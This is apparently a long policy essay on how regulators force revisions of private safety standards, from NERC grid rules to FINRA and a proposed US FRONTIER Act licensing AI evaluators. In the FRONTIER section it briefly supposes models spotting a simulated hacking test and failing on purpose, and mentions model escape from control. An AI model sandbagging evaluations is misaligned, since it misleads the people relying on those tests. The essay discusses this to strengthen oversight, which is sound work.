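A separate rule can change a private standard even when the rule fails, as happened with window blinds, whose cords can strangle children. By 2018 the manufacturers' association had tightened its voluntary standard for off-the-shelf blinds, but the standard still allowed dangerous cords on many custom blinds. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed a mandatory rule for custom blinds in January 2022 and issued it that November.

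The association sued, and in September 2023 a federal appeals court struck the rule down. The court found, among other faults, that the CPSC had not let the public comment properly on some of its data and had mishandled its comparison of costs and benefits. By then the association had already revised its own standard to eliminate most cords on custom blinds, starting in June 2024. The revision came while the CPSC was preparing its rule, after years in which requests had achieved much less, though the manufacturers may also have had other reasons, including lawsuits and customers' fears.

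To credibly threaten a standards committee with regulation, an agency needs the legal power to regulate and enough evidence to survive a court case. NIST's AI centre has no such power, so a committee that ignores its advice risks little. An AI regulator with rule-making power could publish a draft rule and promise to withdraw it if the committee adopts something at least as strict by a set date. The draft would need to be good enough to use, because a committee full of engineers will quickly notice if the agency couldn't run the test it is threatening to impose.

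### When a private revision becomes law by default

For cribs, high chairs, pushchairs and similar products, Congress found a way around the usual lag between a better standard and a better law. A 2008 statute told the CPSC to turn private standards for these products into mandatory ones, and to make them stricter where this would further reduce the risk of injury. Congress amended the statute in 2011 to deal with revisions, which now work as follows:

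1. The private body, usually ASTM International, revises its standard and notifies the CPSC.
2. The CPSC has 90 days to decide whether the revision fails to improve safety. If it does fail, the CPSC can say so and keep the existing mandatory standard.
3. If the CPSC doesn't object, the revision becomes the mandatory standard 180 days after the notification, or on a later date that the CPSC chooses.

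If an agency does nothing, the new edition therefore replaces the old one. The arrangement suits an agency with few staff, because reviewing somebody else's revision takes less work than writing a regulation. The committee also knows which changes count, because the CPSC has grounds to reject one that only makes the product cheaper to test.

A busy agency could let a bad revision through. A committee could bundle ten small improvements with one change that seriously weakens the standard, and 90 days may not be enough to find it. An AI regulator could refuse to start the 90 days until the committee had sent in results for the same models under both the old and new editions.

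The periods for objecting and complying would also have to be shorter. If a committee revised a hacking test every quarter, the 1 January edition would become law on 30 June, after the April edition had come out and a day before the July edition was due. Allowing 30 days to object and 60 to comply might work for new test questions, but only if the arrangement didn't cover the pass mark. Otherwise a private committee could change how much risk the public has to accept whenever the regulator missed a deadline.

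Automatic adoption can't help if the committee never proposes the revision, so the regulator's power to set a stricter rule also matters. ASTM's standard for inclined infant sleepers allowed a slope of up to 30 degrees, although a sleeping baby's head can fall forward on a steep surface and block the airway. After dozens of deaths, the CPSC issued a rule in 2021 that limited the slope of infant sleep products to 10 degrees, which it could do without ASTM's agreement.

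### Authors who take orders

All of these tools are ways to work around an author who can refuse to change a standard, a problem a government avoids by writing its own. In China, ministries and state-run committees prepare mandatory national standards (prefixed GB), and companies may not sell products or provide services that fail to meet them. There are also voluntary national standards (prefixed GB/T). Companies and academics help draft both kinds, but the state decides what becomes mandatory.

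GB 45438-2025, one of the first mandatory standards for AI, requires AI-generated content to carry labels that people can see or hear, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The text of a visible label on a picture must be at least 5 percent as high as the picture's shortest side. The authorities published a draft in September 2024, issued the final text early in 2025 and put it into force on 1 September 2025, less than a year after the draft. EN 18286 took about as long to go from public enquiry to citation, but only after a long drafting stage, and it remains voluntary.

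Part of the difference comes from the subject, since measuring a label is easier than agreeing on good management. But a Chinese agency that found a flaw in the labelling rule could also order the revision, without a formal objection or a lawsuit from manufacturers. The drawback is that little prevents the state from writing its own idea of safety into the text. GB/T 45654-2025, a voluntary standard on the security of generative AI services, lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values". A company or citizen who thinks that political criticism isn't a safety risk cannot vote against the standard.

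The United States has had a milder version of this problem. NIST spent 18 months developing its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and published it in January 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

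The plan justified this as a way to protect free speech and keep ideology out of AI. People can reasonably disagree about whether those subjects belong in a guide to AI risk, and an elected government has a better claim than a technical agency to settle a disagreement about values. But whether a model spreads falsehoods, or works worse for some groups than for others, is partly a factual question, and the plan cited no new evidence that these risks were smaller than NIST had thought. It also specified which words to remove before anyone had reviewed the text.

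A private committee could have refused the change, but NIST has little room to do so because it is part of the Commerce Department and answers to the president's appointees. This authority would let a government add an urgent test within weeks of an accident, but it also allows the removal of an inconvenient one, and the next government can reverse either change. Companies that expect such reversals have less reason to build their procedures around the framework. Foreign regulators who might have borrowed it have to ask whether a given change was made because of new evidence or because a new government was elected.

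The framework's voluntary status gave it little protection from being changed. An American agency that wants to change a binding regulation normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend its reasons in court, as the CPSC found with window blinds. Voluntary guidance usually escapes these requirements, even when many companies follow it. A legislature could extend some of them to AI evaluation standards without slowing the agency in an emergency. The agency could add a test at once and take comments afterwards, but could remove one only after publishing evidence that the test no longer worked or that the danger had passed. The infant-products law already treats strengthening and weakening a standard differently, since the CPSC can reject a revision only by finding that it doesn't improve safety.

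## Ordering a revision under statute in electricity, finance and horse racing

A legislature can also give a regulator power over the private body that writes the standards. In the American electricity industry, a private organisation writes the reliability standards, but a federal agency can order it to write a new one or change an old one. In finance and horse racing, federal agencies can rewrite the private bodies' rules directly.

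### How section 215 works

Reliability standards for the American grid were voluntary when a blackout hit the northeastern United States on 14 August 2003. According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), draft bills for mandatory standards had existed since 1998, but Congress passed one only in 2005, under pressure from the blackout. That law added section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

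Section 215 divides the work between the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, and a single private organisation that FERC certifies. In 2006 FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Under the text in the U.S. Code, the process works like this:

1. NERC drafts a standard, with public notice, a chance to comment and a balance of interests, and files it with FERC.
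2. FERC may approve the standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not on how the standard affects competition.
3. If FERC disapproves any part, it sends the standard back to NERC. It can't correct the text itself.
4. FERC may also order NERC, on its own initiative or after a complaint, to submit a new or modified standard on "a specific matter".
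5. An approved standard binds every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage grid. NERC can fine violators, subject to FERC's review, and FERC can also enforce the standard directly.

FERC also has power over NERC itself. It can change NERC's rules of procedure, and its regulations provide for fining NERC or withdrawing its certification. Withdrawal is a weak threat because no other organisation is ready to replace NERC.

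FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the first 107 standards that NERC proposed. When a standard was enforceable but needed significant improvement, FERC approved it and ordered the improvements at the same time, a practice it still follows.

### The members who voted down a federal order

One of those 2007 orders concerned FAC-008, a standard on how companies calculate how much power their equipment can carry. FERC wanted owners to identify the component that limits each facility and, for critical facilities, to work out how much more power could flow if that component were no longer the limit. Some companies objected that this served commercial purposes and had little to do with reliability. FERC rejected the objection, and nobody asked for a rehearing.

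The companies then voted the requirement down. NERC's industry volunteers drafted a version that included it, which won 70.01 percent in November 2008, above the two-thirds it needed. Because some opponents had given reasons for their votes, NERC's rules required a second ballot. Support fell to 57.37 percent in December, which ended the project, and NERC started again with a draft that left the requirement out.

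FERC complained in its *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* (2010) that just over a third of the voters could therefore veto a federal order, and it told NERC to change its procedures. NERC and several trade associations protested that this would let FERC dictate the content of standards. FERC replied that September, in its *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration, and Denying Request* (2010), that NERC could choose a different technical approach but could not merely consider the order. It had to submit something that addressed FERC's concern equally well.

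NERC's solution was a new Section 321 of its rules, which FERC approved in its *Order on Compliance Filing* (2011). If members reject a draft written in response to a FERC order, NERC's board can call a technical conference and hold another vote, in which opponents who give no written reasons don't count against the draft. The board can then adopt a draft that gets only 60 percent of the vote. It can also bypass the vote by having NERC's standards committee or staff write the text, taking public comments for 45 days and adopting the result. A standard adopted without a vote can't become an American National Standard because it doesn't meet the consensus requirements of ANSI, which grants that title.

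Four years passed between the original order on FAC-008 and the approval of Section 321. Congress had required NERC to obey such orders but had left the vote on revisions to companies that were under no such obligation. A similar law for AI should include, from its first version, a way to proceed when a vote fails.

### Metcalf and the 90-day deadline

On 16 April 2013 gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. FERC took no immediate regulatory action, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. In February 2014 Jon Wellinghoff, who had chaired FERC during the attack, described it in press interviews. On 7 February four senators wrote to FERC and NERC to ask whether the grid was adequately protected.

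Four weeks later, on 7 March, the commissioners used their section 215 power to order NERC to file a standard within 90 days (FERC, *Order Directing Filing of Standards*, 2014). The standard had to require grid companies to identify their most critical facilities, assess the threats to them and adopt security plans, with someone outside the company checking the work. NERC shortened its usual comment and voting periods and filed the standard, CIP-014, on 23 May, after 77 days.

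FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) approved CIP-014 on 20 November and took effect on 26 January 2015. The standard was to bind companies from 1 October 2015, the start of the first calendar quarter beginning at least six months after the order took effect.

| Period | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Attack to FERC's order | 10½ months |
| NERC's drafting and voting | 2½ months |
| FERC's review | 6 months |
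| Time for companies to prepare | 10½ months |
| **Attack to binding standard** | **29½ months** |

The private committee was the fastest part of the process. FERC took more than twice as long to review the standard as NERC had taken to write it. The public pressure that prompted the order came only after a former chairman talked to the press.

FERC got most of what it had asked for. CIP-014 requires the assessments, the security plans and the outside checks, although a company can reject a checker's recommendation if it documents its reasons. But NERC had limited the standard to substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, a word FERC hadn't asked for. FERC (2014) thought companies could interpret the word too narrowly, and noted that a utility which had helped draft the standard agreed that the term needed interpretation. FERC gave NERC six months to remove the word or fix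 the problem another way. NERC removed it, and FERC approved the new edition in July 2015.

FERC dropped one requirement of its original order, a procedure by which it could add facilities to a company's critical list or remove them. NERC had left this out. FERC at first proposed to insist on it, but most commenters were opposed, and it decided to audit a sample of companies instead. It also accepted NERC's decision to leave out power stations, since the grid can usually cope with losing one.

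### The Texas freeze and three editions of EOP-012

In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power stations across Texas and the south-central United States. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died. Staff of FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies opened a joint inquiry on 16 February. Their report of 16 November made 28 recommendations, including several for stronger reliability standards.

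NERC filed the first new cold-weather standards in June 2021. FERC's orders of 2023 and 2024 attribute them to recommendations made after an earlier freeze in January 2018. That is more plausible than FERC's 2025 account, which attributes them to the November report, because that report didn't yet exist when NERC filed them. The standards required power station owners to have cold-weather plans, and that requirement became binding on 1 April 2023, more than five years after the 2018 freeze.

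The main response to the 2021 disaster was a new standard, EOP-012, which makes owners protect their equipment against freezing.

| Edition | Filed by NERC | Approved by FERC | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-012-1 | 28 October 2022 | 16 February 2023 | Never, because the second edition replaced it |
| EOP-012-2 | 16 February 2024 | 27 June 2024 | 1 October 2024 |
| EOP-012-3 | 10 April 2025 | 18 September 2025 | 1 October 2025 |

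The first edition of the standard let an owner avoid protecting a power station by declaring a "technical, commercial, or operational" constraint, but it didn't define those words or require anyone to check the declaration. Existing power stations had to be able to run for only one hour in extreme cold, and their owners had about five years to comply. FERC approved the text in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1* (2023), but ordered changes on all these points, most of them within 12 months. It pointed out that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2011. According to Sidley's *FERC Approves New Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards* (2023), this first package covered only about half of the inquiry's recommendations on standards.

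NERC's members then voted down a draft of the second edition. Utility Dive reported that the chair of NERC's board had warned that NERC might miss the deadline of 16 February 2024. NERC filed on that day. The new edition defined a constraint, but an owner could still claim that protection was not available at "reasonable cost" or consistent with "good business practices".

FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024) found parts of the second edition "not fully responsive". A council of regional grid operators wanted FERC to send the whole standard back, but FERC declined because the first edition would then have taken effect on 1 October 2024 with its loophole intact. An agency that can't edit the text will often have to accept a poor standard to avoid a worse one. FERC approved the second edition and gave NERC nine months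 to make five changes.

The members rejected those changes too. NERC (2025) reports 44.54 percent in favour on the last ballot, only about two points more than on the one before. In January 2025 the board used Section 321 to bypass the vote. NERC filed the third edition on 10 April, two weeks after the nine-month deadline.

On NERC's timetable, the third edition would have taken effect on 1 January 2026. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) brought the date forward to 1 October 2025 so that the standard would apply before winter. FERC therefore has a limited power to edit a standard, or at least its dates.

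### Did FERC get what it asked for?

EOP-012 placed no binding duty on power station owners until 43 months after the Texas freeze, and the edition that closed most of the loophole came a year later. Even EN 18286, the EU's late quality management standard, went from request to legal effect slightly faster. Existing power stations had until October 2025 to be capable of running in extreme cold or have a plan to become so. A plan that involves new equipment can take another 48 months, so some stations that were running during the freeze could lawfully remain unprotected until late 2029.

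FERC eventually got most of the changes it wanted to the loophole. The third edition replaces the references to reasonable cost and good business practices with a list of permitted constraints. An enforcement body, usually one of NERC's regional partners, must approve each declaration of a constraint, and owners must review it every three years instead of every five. Power stations that open from October 2027 must be able to run in extreme cold from the start, unless they have an approved constraint.

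An owner can still claim a constraint on grounds of cost if protecting a power station would make it close early without an acceptable replacement, or would lead the owner to cancel a new one. The grid operators and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told FERC that these tests were too subjective. FERC had also asked for shorter repair deadlines. If a unit freezes, its owner must now normally fix it before the following December, but has up to three years after the event to fix its other similar units.

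FERC was still uneasy about the three years, but declined to order a fourth edition because it thought companies needed a settled text more than another small improvement. It ordered NERC to report every two years, from October 2026 to October 2034, on how many exemptions owners had claimed and how these affected the grid.

EOP-012 took longer than CIP-014 partly because it cost the voters more. CIP-014 mostly requires companies to assess risks and make plans, while EOP-012 can require an owner to insulate or rebuild equipment. FERC also ordered a complete CIP-014 within 90 days after Metcalf. After the freeze, NERC drafted the first edition of EOP-012 on its own two-stage plan, and FERC set deadlines only for the corrections. An AI regulator should expect the same resistance to a standard that could delay a profitable model, and should set a deadline at the start.

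### The SEC's power to rewrite private rules

Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a stronger power over the private organisations that regulate stockbrokers and exchanges. FINRA, the best known of these, writes rules of conduct, examines its members and can fine or expel them. Almost every American broker that deals with the public must join it.

FINRA normally starts a rule change by filing a proposed rule with the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment and must approve it if it is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act. Much of FINRA's rulebook has developed this way, and SEC staff often ask for changes before a proposal is final.

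If FINRA won't propose a rule, section 19(c) of the Act allows the SEC to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rulebook. The SEC must publish the text and its reasons, hear written and oral views, and issue the amendment as a regulation, but it doesn't need a vote of FINRA's members. With this power, FERC could have deleted the vague exemption from EOP-012 in 2023 instead of waiting for two more editions, although it would still have needed to write a workable replacement.

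The SEC rarely uses section 19(c). In 1988 it used the section to amend the stock exchanges' rules and stop them from listing companies that reduced the voting rights of existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck down the amendment in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990) because it regulated corporate governance, which Congress had mostly left to the states. The exchanges later adopted similar rules with the SEC's encouragement. An agency that can amend private rules is still bound by its statute, but the power strengthens its bargaining position because the private bodies know it could act alone.

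### How much power can a private body have?

The US Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress. Courts have long allowed Congress to leave details to government agencies, but they are more suspicious when Congress gives power to private parties. Lawyers call the resulting limits the **private nondelegation doctrine**.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had allowed the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal to agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners. The agreement then bound every other producer. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it let some companies regulate others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

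Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or modify. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the law because the producers worked under the commission's authority. Under that ruling, private companies could help write the rules as long as a public body made the final decision.

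A 2008 law on train punctuality fell between these two cases. Congress told Amtrak, the passenger rail company, and the Federal Railroad Administration to write punctuality standards together, with an arbitrator to settle any disagreement. The standards affected freight railways, whose tracks Amtrak uses. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the arrangement because it considered Amtrak private and the agency could not overrule it. The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose and sent the case back.

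In 2016 the appeals court held that the law also violated due process, because it let Amtrak, a self-interested company, regulate the freight railways with which it competes for use of the tracks. In 2018 the court upheld the rest of the law without the arbitrator, because the agency could then refuse any standard it disliked.

The Supreme Court's most recent major ruling on private delegation, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), was more permissive. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms companies to pay for services in poor and rural areas, and a private company calculates the figures behind the charge. Opponents complained that the FCC almost always accepted the company's figures. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three because the company only made recommendations and the FCC kept the power to decide. An agency may therefore rely heavily on private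 experts, as long as it can overrule them.

### Horse racing and the missing power to edit

Congress tested the boundary again with the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, which recognised a private, non-profit authority and had it write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Each rule needed approval from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could refuse only if the rule was inconsistent with the Act or with rules it had already approved. The FTC could recommend changes but couldn't make them itself, except by issuing interim rules in urgent cases.

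Racehorse owners and trainers sued, and on 18 November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the statute unconstitutional. The court reasoned that the FTC could check whether a rule was consistent with the statute but not whether it was good policy, so the private authority had the final say on policy.

Six weeks later, on 29 December 2022, Congress amended the law to give the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, in wording taken almost directly from section 19(c). The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, upheld the amended Act in March 2023. Even the Fifth Circuit agreed in July 2024 that the amendment had fixed the problem with the rules.

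The courts then disagreed about enforcement. The authority can investigate trainers, search their premises and impose penalties, and the FTC reviews its decisions only afterwards. The Fifth Circuit held in the same July 2024 ruling that this gave a private body too much government power. The Sixth Circuit had accepted this arrangement because the FTC could use its new power to write rules that restrain the authority's investigators. The Eighth Circuit agreed with the Sixth in September 2024.

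On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside rulings on both sides of this split and told the lower courts to reconsider the cases in light of *Consumers' Research*. That reopened the argument about enforcement but cast little doubt on the power to edit, because *Consumers' Research* depended on the agency's authority to decide.

| Private body | Agency | When the agency can refuse a rule | How it can get a different one |
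|---|---|---|---|
| NERC | FERC | If the standard is not in the public interest, among other grounds | Orders NERC to submit one |
| FINRA | SEC | If the rule is inconsistent with the Exchange Act | Writes it |
| Horse-racing authority, 2020 | FTC | If the rule is inconsistent with the Act or approved rules | Recommends changes, or issues an interim rule in urgent cases |
| Horse-racing authority, since December 2022 | FTC | As in 2020 | Writes it |

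### Alpine Securities and expulsion without review

FINRA has also had difficulty with enforcement. It accused Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, of charging customers improper fees, and ordered the firm to stop. In 2023 FINRA claimed Alpine had disobeyed and began a fast procedure to expel it. Because brokers must belong to FINRA, expulsion would have closed most of Alpine's business at once. The SEC could have reviewed the decision, but probably not before Alpine had collapsed.

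Alpine argued that a private body could not have this power. On 22 November 2024 the D.C. Circuit agreed in part, holding that Alpine was likely to succeed in showing that FINRA may not expel a member before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The court let FINRA continue its hearing in the meantime, though one of the three judges would have stopped it.

The decision came at an early stage of the case, concerned only fast-track expulsion and did not affect FINRA's power to write rules. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to consider a broader challenge, but the Court declined on 2 June 2025. FINRA can therefore still do most of its work, although it may have to wait for the SEC's review before it puts a firm out of business.

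If a private AI body with the power to stop a release had to wait three months for an agency to review its decision, people could copy an open-weight model all over the world in the meantime. But letting the private body block the release first could put a small developer out of business before any public official had looked at the evidence. The obvious compromise is for the private body to run the test and for a public official to sign a short-term order, perhaps within 48 hours, with a full review to follow. The agency would need someone on duty who understood the test.

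### Must a public agency be able to revise an AI body's rules?

An American AI standards body doesn't need a supervising agency if its standards are voluntary. The planned industry body, SAFA, could publish test methods without raising a question under *Carter Coal*. The question arises when the law requires developers to follow the standards, as it would under the proposal for an AI equivalent of FINRA.

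The cases require the private body to be subordinate to a public one, which is slightly weaker than requiring the public body to be "able to revise" the standards. NERC's standards have bound the electricity industry since 2007 even though FERC can't edit them, but FERC can reject a standard as bad policy and order a better one. The original horse-racing law gave the FTC neither power, so that law's failure in the Fifth Circuit doesn't prove that every agency must be able to rewrite the text. A strict court might still object to section 215. The wording of section 19(c) is safer for a new law, because even the court that had struck down the horse-racing Act accepted it.

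Congress could also avoid the issue by giving the private body no binding power and leaving an agency to incorporate its standards by reference. This is the most legally cautious choice, but it would be too slow for tests that go out of date within months.

The practical case for a power to edit standards is stronger than the constitutional case. FERC first ordered a fix for the exemptions in EOP-012 in February 2023 and approved a satisfactory one 31 months later. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time. Even FERC's fastest example, CIP-014, took almost 19 months from the order to a binding standard.

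An agency with few specialists could damage a test by editing it without fully understanding it, so a good law would probably make direct editing the fallback. The agency would first order a revision by a fixed date, and the private body could answer with an equally effective alternative, as NERC can. If the body missed the date or sent back an inadequate revision, the agency could issue its own text, which would apply until the body produced a better one. Any text the agency issued in an emergency, before consulting anyone, would expire after, say, six months.

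The Amtrak ruling suggests that a body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could be vulnerable to legal challenge if it set binding rules for smaller competitors, even with a government agency supervising it. Section 215 requires NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates, and NERC's board can overrule their votes. An AI body would need a similar board, with a majority of members who don't work for developers or own shares in them.

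## Licensing independent evaluators and replacing outdated methods

NERC and the horse-racing authority each have a monopoly on writing their industry's rules, so a federal agency needs a way to make them fix a bad rule. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill before Congress, would avoid such a monopoly in AI by having private evaluators compete. Congress would set the aim, and each evaluator would propose its own methods for judging whether a developer had met it. The Commerce Department would license these evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), and could remove an outdated method by revoking the licence of the evaluator that used it.

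Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company:

- Every such developer must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents.
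- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must also retain an IVO.

An analysis on LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, puts roughly five companies in the top group. A developer must meet both financial tests to be in that group, so a company that had spent $15 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would need neither an auditor nor an IVO, however capable its model.

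The auditor checks whether the developer did what it promised in its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards built on it are good enough.

To get a licence, an evaluator submits a plan that describes its benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe corrections, how it will keep up with new models, and who will do the work. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, can approve the plan only after finding that the evaluator is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

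### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

Congress would set "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as the aim. The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon the model helped with, a cyberattack or serious crime it committed without meaningful human oversight, or its escape from control.

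This is more useful to an evaluator than the EU's phrase "judged to be acceptable", because it identifies the two things to compare. But it omits most of the information needed to compare them.

Suppose experts expect a model to bring $130 billion of benefits over its life, and the only catastrophe they fear is an epidemic that would kill a million people. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million. At that price the epidemic would cost $13 trillion, so the model is acceptable as long as the chance of an epidemic is below 1 percent. If models already on sale provide nine-tenths of those benefits, an evaluator that counts only the extra $13 billion would set the limit at 0.1 percent.

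Both evaluators have followed the definition, but one tolerates ten times as much risk as the other. The bill doesn't specify which benefits count, how to value a death, or whether to use the best estimate of a risk or its upper bound. Those two figures can be far apart. For example, 60 trials with no successes are consistent with a success rate anywhere from zero to 4.9 percent.

The definition also lets a more profitable model be more dangerous. Many people would refuse a 1 percent chance of a million deaths whatever they got in return, especially if most of the benefits went to other people. Congress could address this by adding an absolute limit on risk, but the July text has none.

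The Under Secretary could close some of these gaps, because the licensing rules must include minimum requirements for assessments. Those rules could set the value assigned to a death and the baseline for measuring benefits. If they don't, a developer can look for the evaluator whose calculations give it the most favorable result.

### One round of assessment

An IVO would continuously monitor its developer, including models the developer uses only internally. It would choose how often to report, but at least every six months. If it learned between reports that an earlier conclusion no longer held, it would have to send a supplemental report, which would have shorter deadlines.

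| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO sends its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary | At least every six months | Within 7 days of deciding that an earlier conclusion no longer holds |
| Developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| IVO gives an opinion on whether that is adequate | Within 7 days of the reply | Within 7 days of the reply |
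| Developer reports to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of receiving the findings | Within 21 days of receiving the findings |

If the IVO delivers a regular report on 1 March, the developer has until 15 March to reply. The IVO must then judge the reply by 22 March at the latest. By 31 March, the developer must send its own report, with the IVO's opinion, to the Commerce Department and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original findings. The Under Secretary can review a redaction that looks too broad.

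A month is a short time for a company to change its safeguards. But a developer doesn't need the IVO's approval before a release, so it could release a new model on 2 March and withdraw nothing while the correspondence continued. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a substantial change to a model, but the public may already be using the model by then.

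### How an outdated method loses its licence

Supporters of the bill think this arrangement would keep up with the technology better than fixed standards. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing evaluators "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model and so has an interest in its success, argues that competing evaluators could improve their methods while the government revoked the licences of those whose work proved inadequate.

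The bill treats the rules for developers and the methods of evaluators differently. The Under Secretary must write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year, but can decide whether to change them. Any change must go through public notice and comment, which is slow, but these requirements cover what a framework must contain and should become outdated more slowly than a test.

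The bill lists findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an evaluator's licence, including that "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete". Suppose an IVO tests hacking ability with 60 simulated hospital networks, and new models begin to recognise the simulation and fail on purpose. The IVO must find a better test or lose its business, while other IVOs can go on using theirs. The Under Secretary doesn't have to persuade a committee to rewrite the test or wait for an industry vote.

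The revocation rule is weak because it applies only after someone finds a method obsolete. The bill doesn't define obsolescence or say how often officials must look for it, and licences have no expiry date. An Under Secretary with few specialists could leave a useless test in place for years without breaking the law. It would be safer for licences to expire every year unless the evaluator showed, with results from current models, that its tests still separated dangerous models from safe ones, because outdated methods would then lapse even if officials did nothing.

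Even a well-informed official might hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence. If only three IVOs existed and one assessed two of the five biggest developers, revoking its licence would leave those developers without an evaluator while another IVO learned their systems. The European Commission has the same problem when it considers withdrawing a standard before a replacement is ready. The licensing rules could reduce this problem by giving an IVO, say, 60 days to replace an outdated method before it loses its licence.

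An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have lacked adequate safeguards. It keeps the licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the failure happened because the developer refused to make it. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, but it may also encourage them to recommend every correction they can think of, so that one of them covers whatever goes wrong later. Officials can find a careless evaluator before a disaster by ordering another assessment to reproduce its results.

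### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review them and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted.

Raising the financial thresholds makes sense when inflation pushes small companies over them. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If efficiency doubles every year, a dangerous ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 5 × 10^25 in two years, half the computing threshold. The developer would then have no obligations under the Act unless another of its models was covered. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency, which usually justify a lower computing threshold, but doesn't allow the official to lower it.

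Sponsors may have wanted to stop an agency from gradually extending its authority to start-ups and universities without asking Congress. That worry is reasonable, and a narrower power would address it. For example, the Under Secretary could be allowed to lower the computing threshold only for companies that passed the financial tests, or only after showing that a model below the threshold had a specified dangerous capability.

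### Evaluators who need their clients

The developer chooses and pays its IVO. Bond issuers have had the same relationship with rating agencies since the 1970s, and it worked badly before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that expected a poor rating for a package of mortgages could take its business to another agency. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

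An IVO could be under even more pressure than a large rating agency, which has thousands of clients and can risk losing a few. An IVO would have about five possible clients, and one of them might provide all its income.

The bill does have some protections. The IVO would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide a bad report from the government. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing where an IVO's money comes from. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the evaluators were independent of the industry.

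But the developer may still replace a strict IVO with a milder one when the contract ends. The bill is also less strict about IVOs than about the annual auditors. It bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the auditor's pay from depending on the result. The section on IVOs includes neither ban, although IVOs' work matters more, so the Under Secretary would have to add them by regulation.

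Licensed IVOs would also be protected from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless there was "clear and convincing evidence" that wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Some protection is probably necessary, because no small firm could buy insurance against a disaster that cost billions. But losing the licence would then be almost the only penalty for careless work, which doesn't fit well with Fathom's description of evaluators as "accountable for real-world outcomes". Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen.

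One remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign credit rating agencies to complicated securities, but the final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The Commission never adopted such a system.

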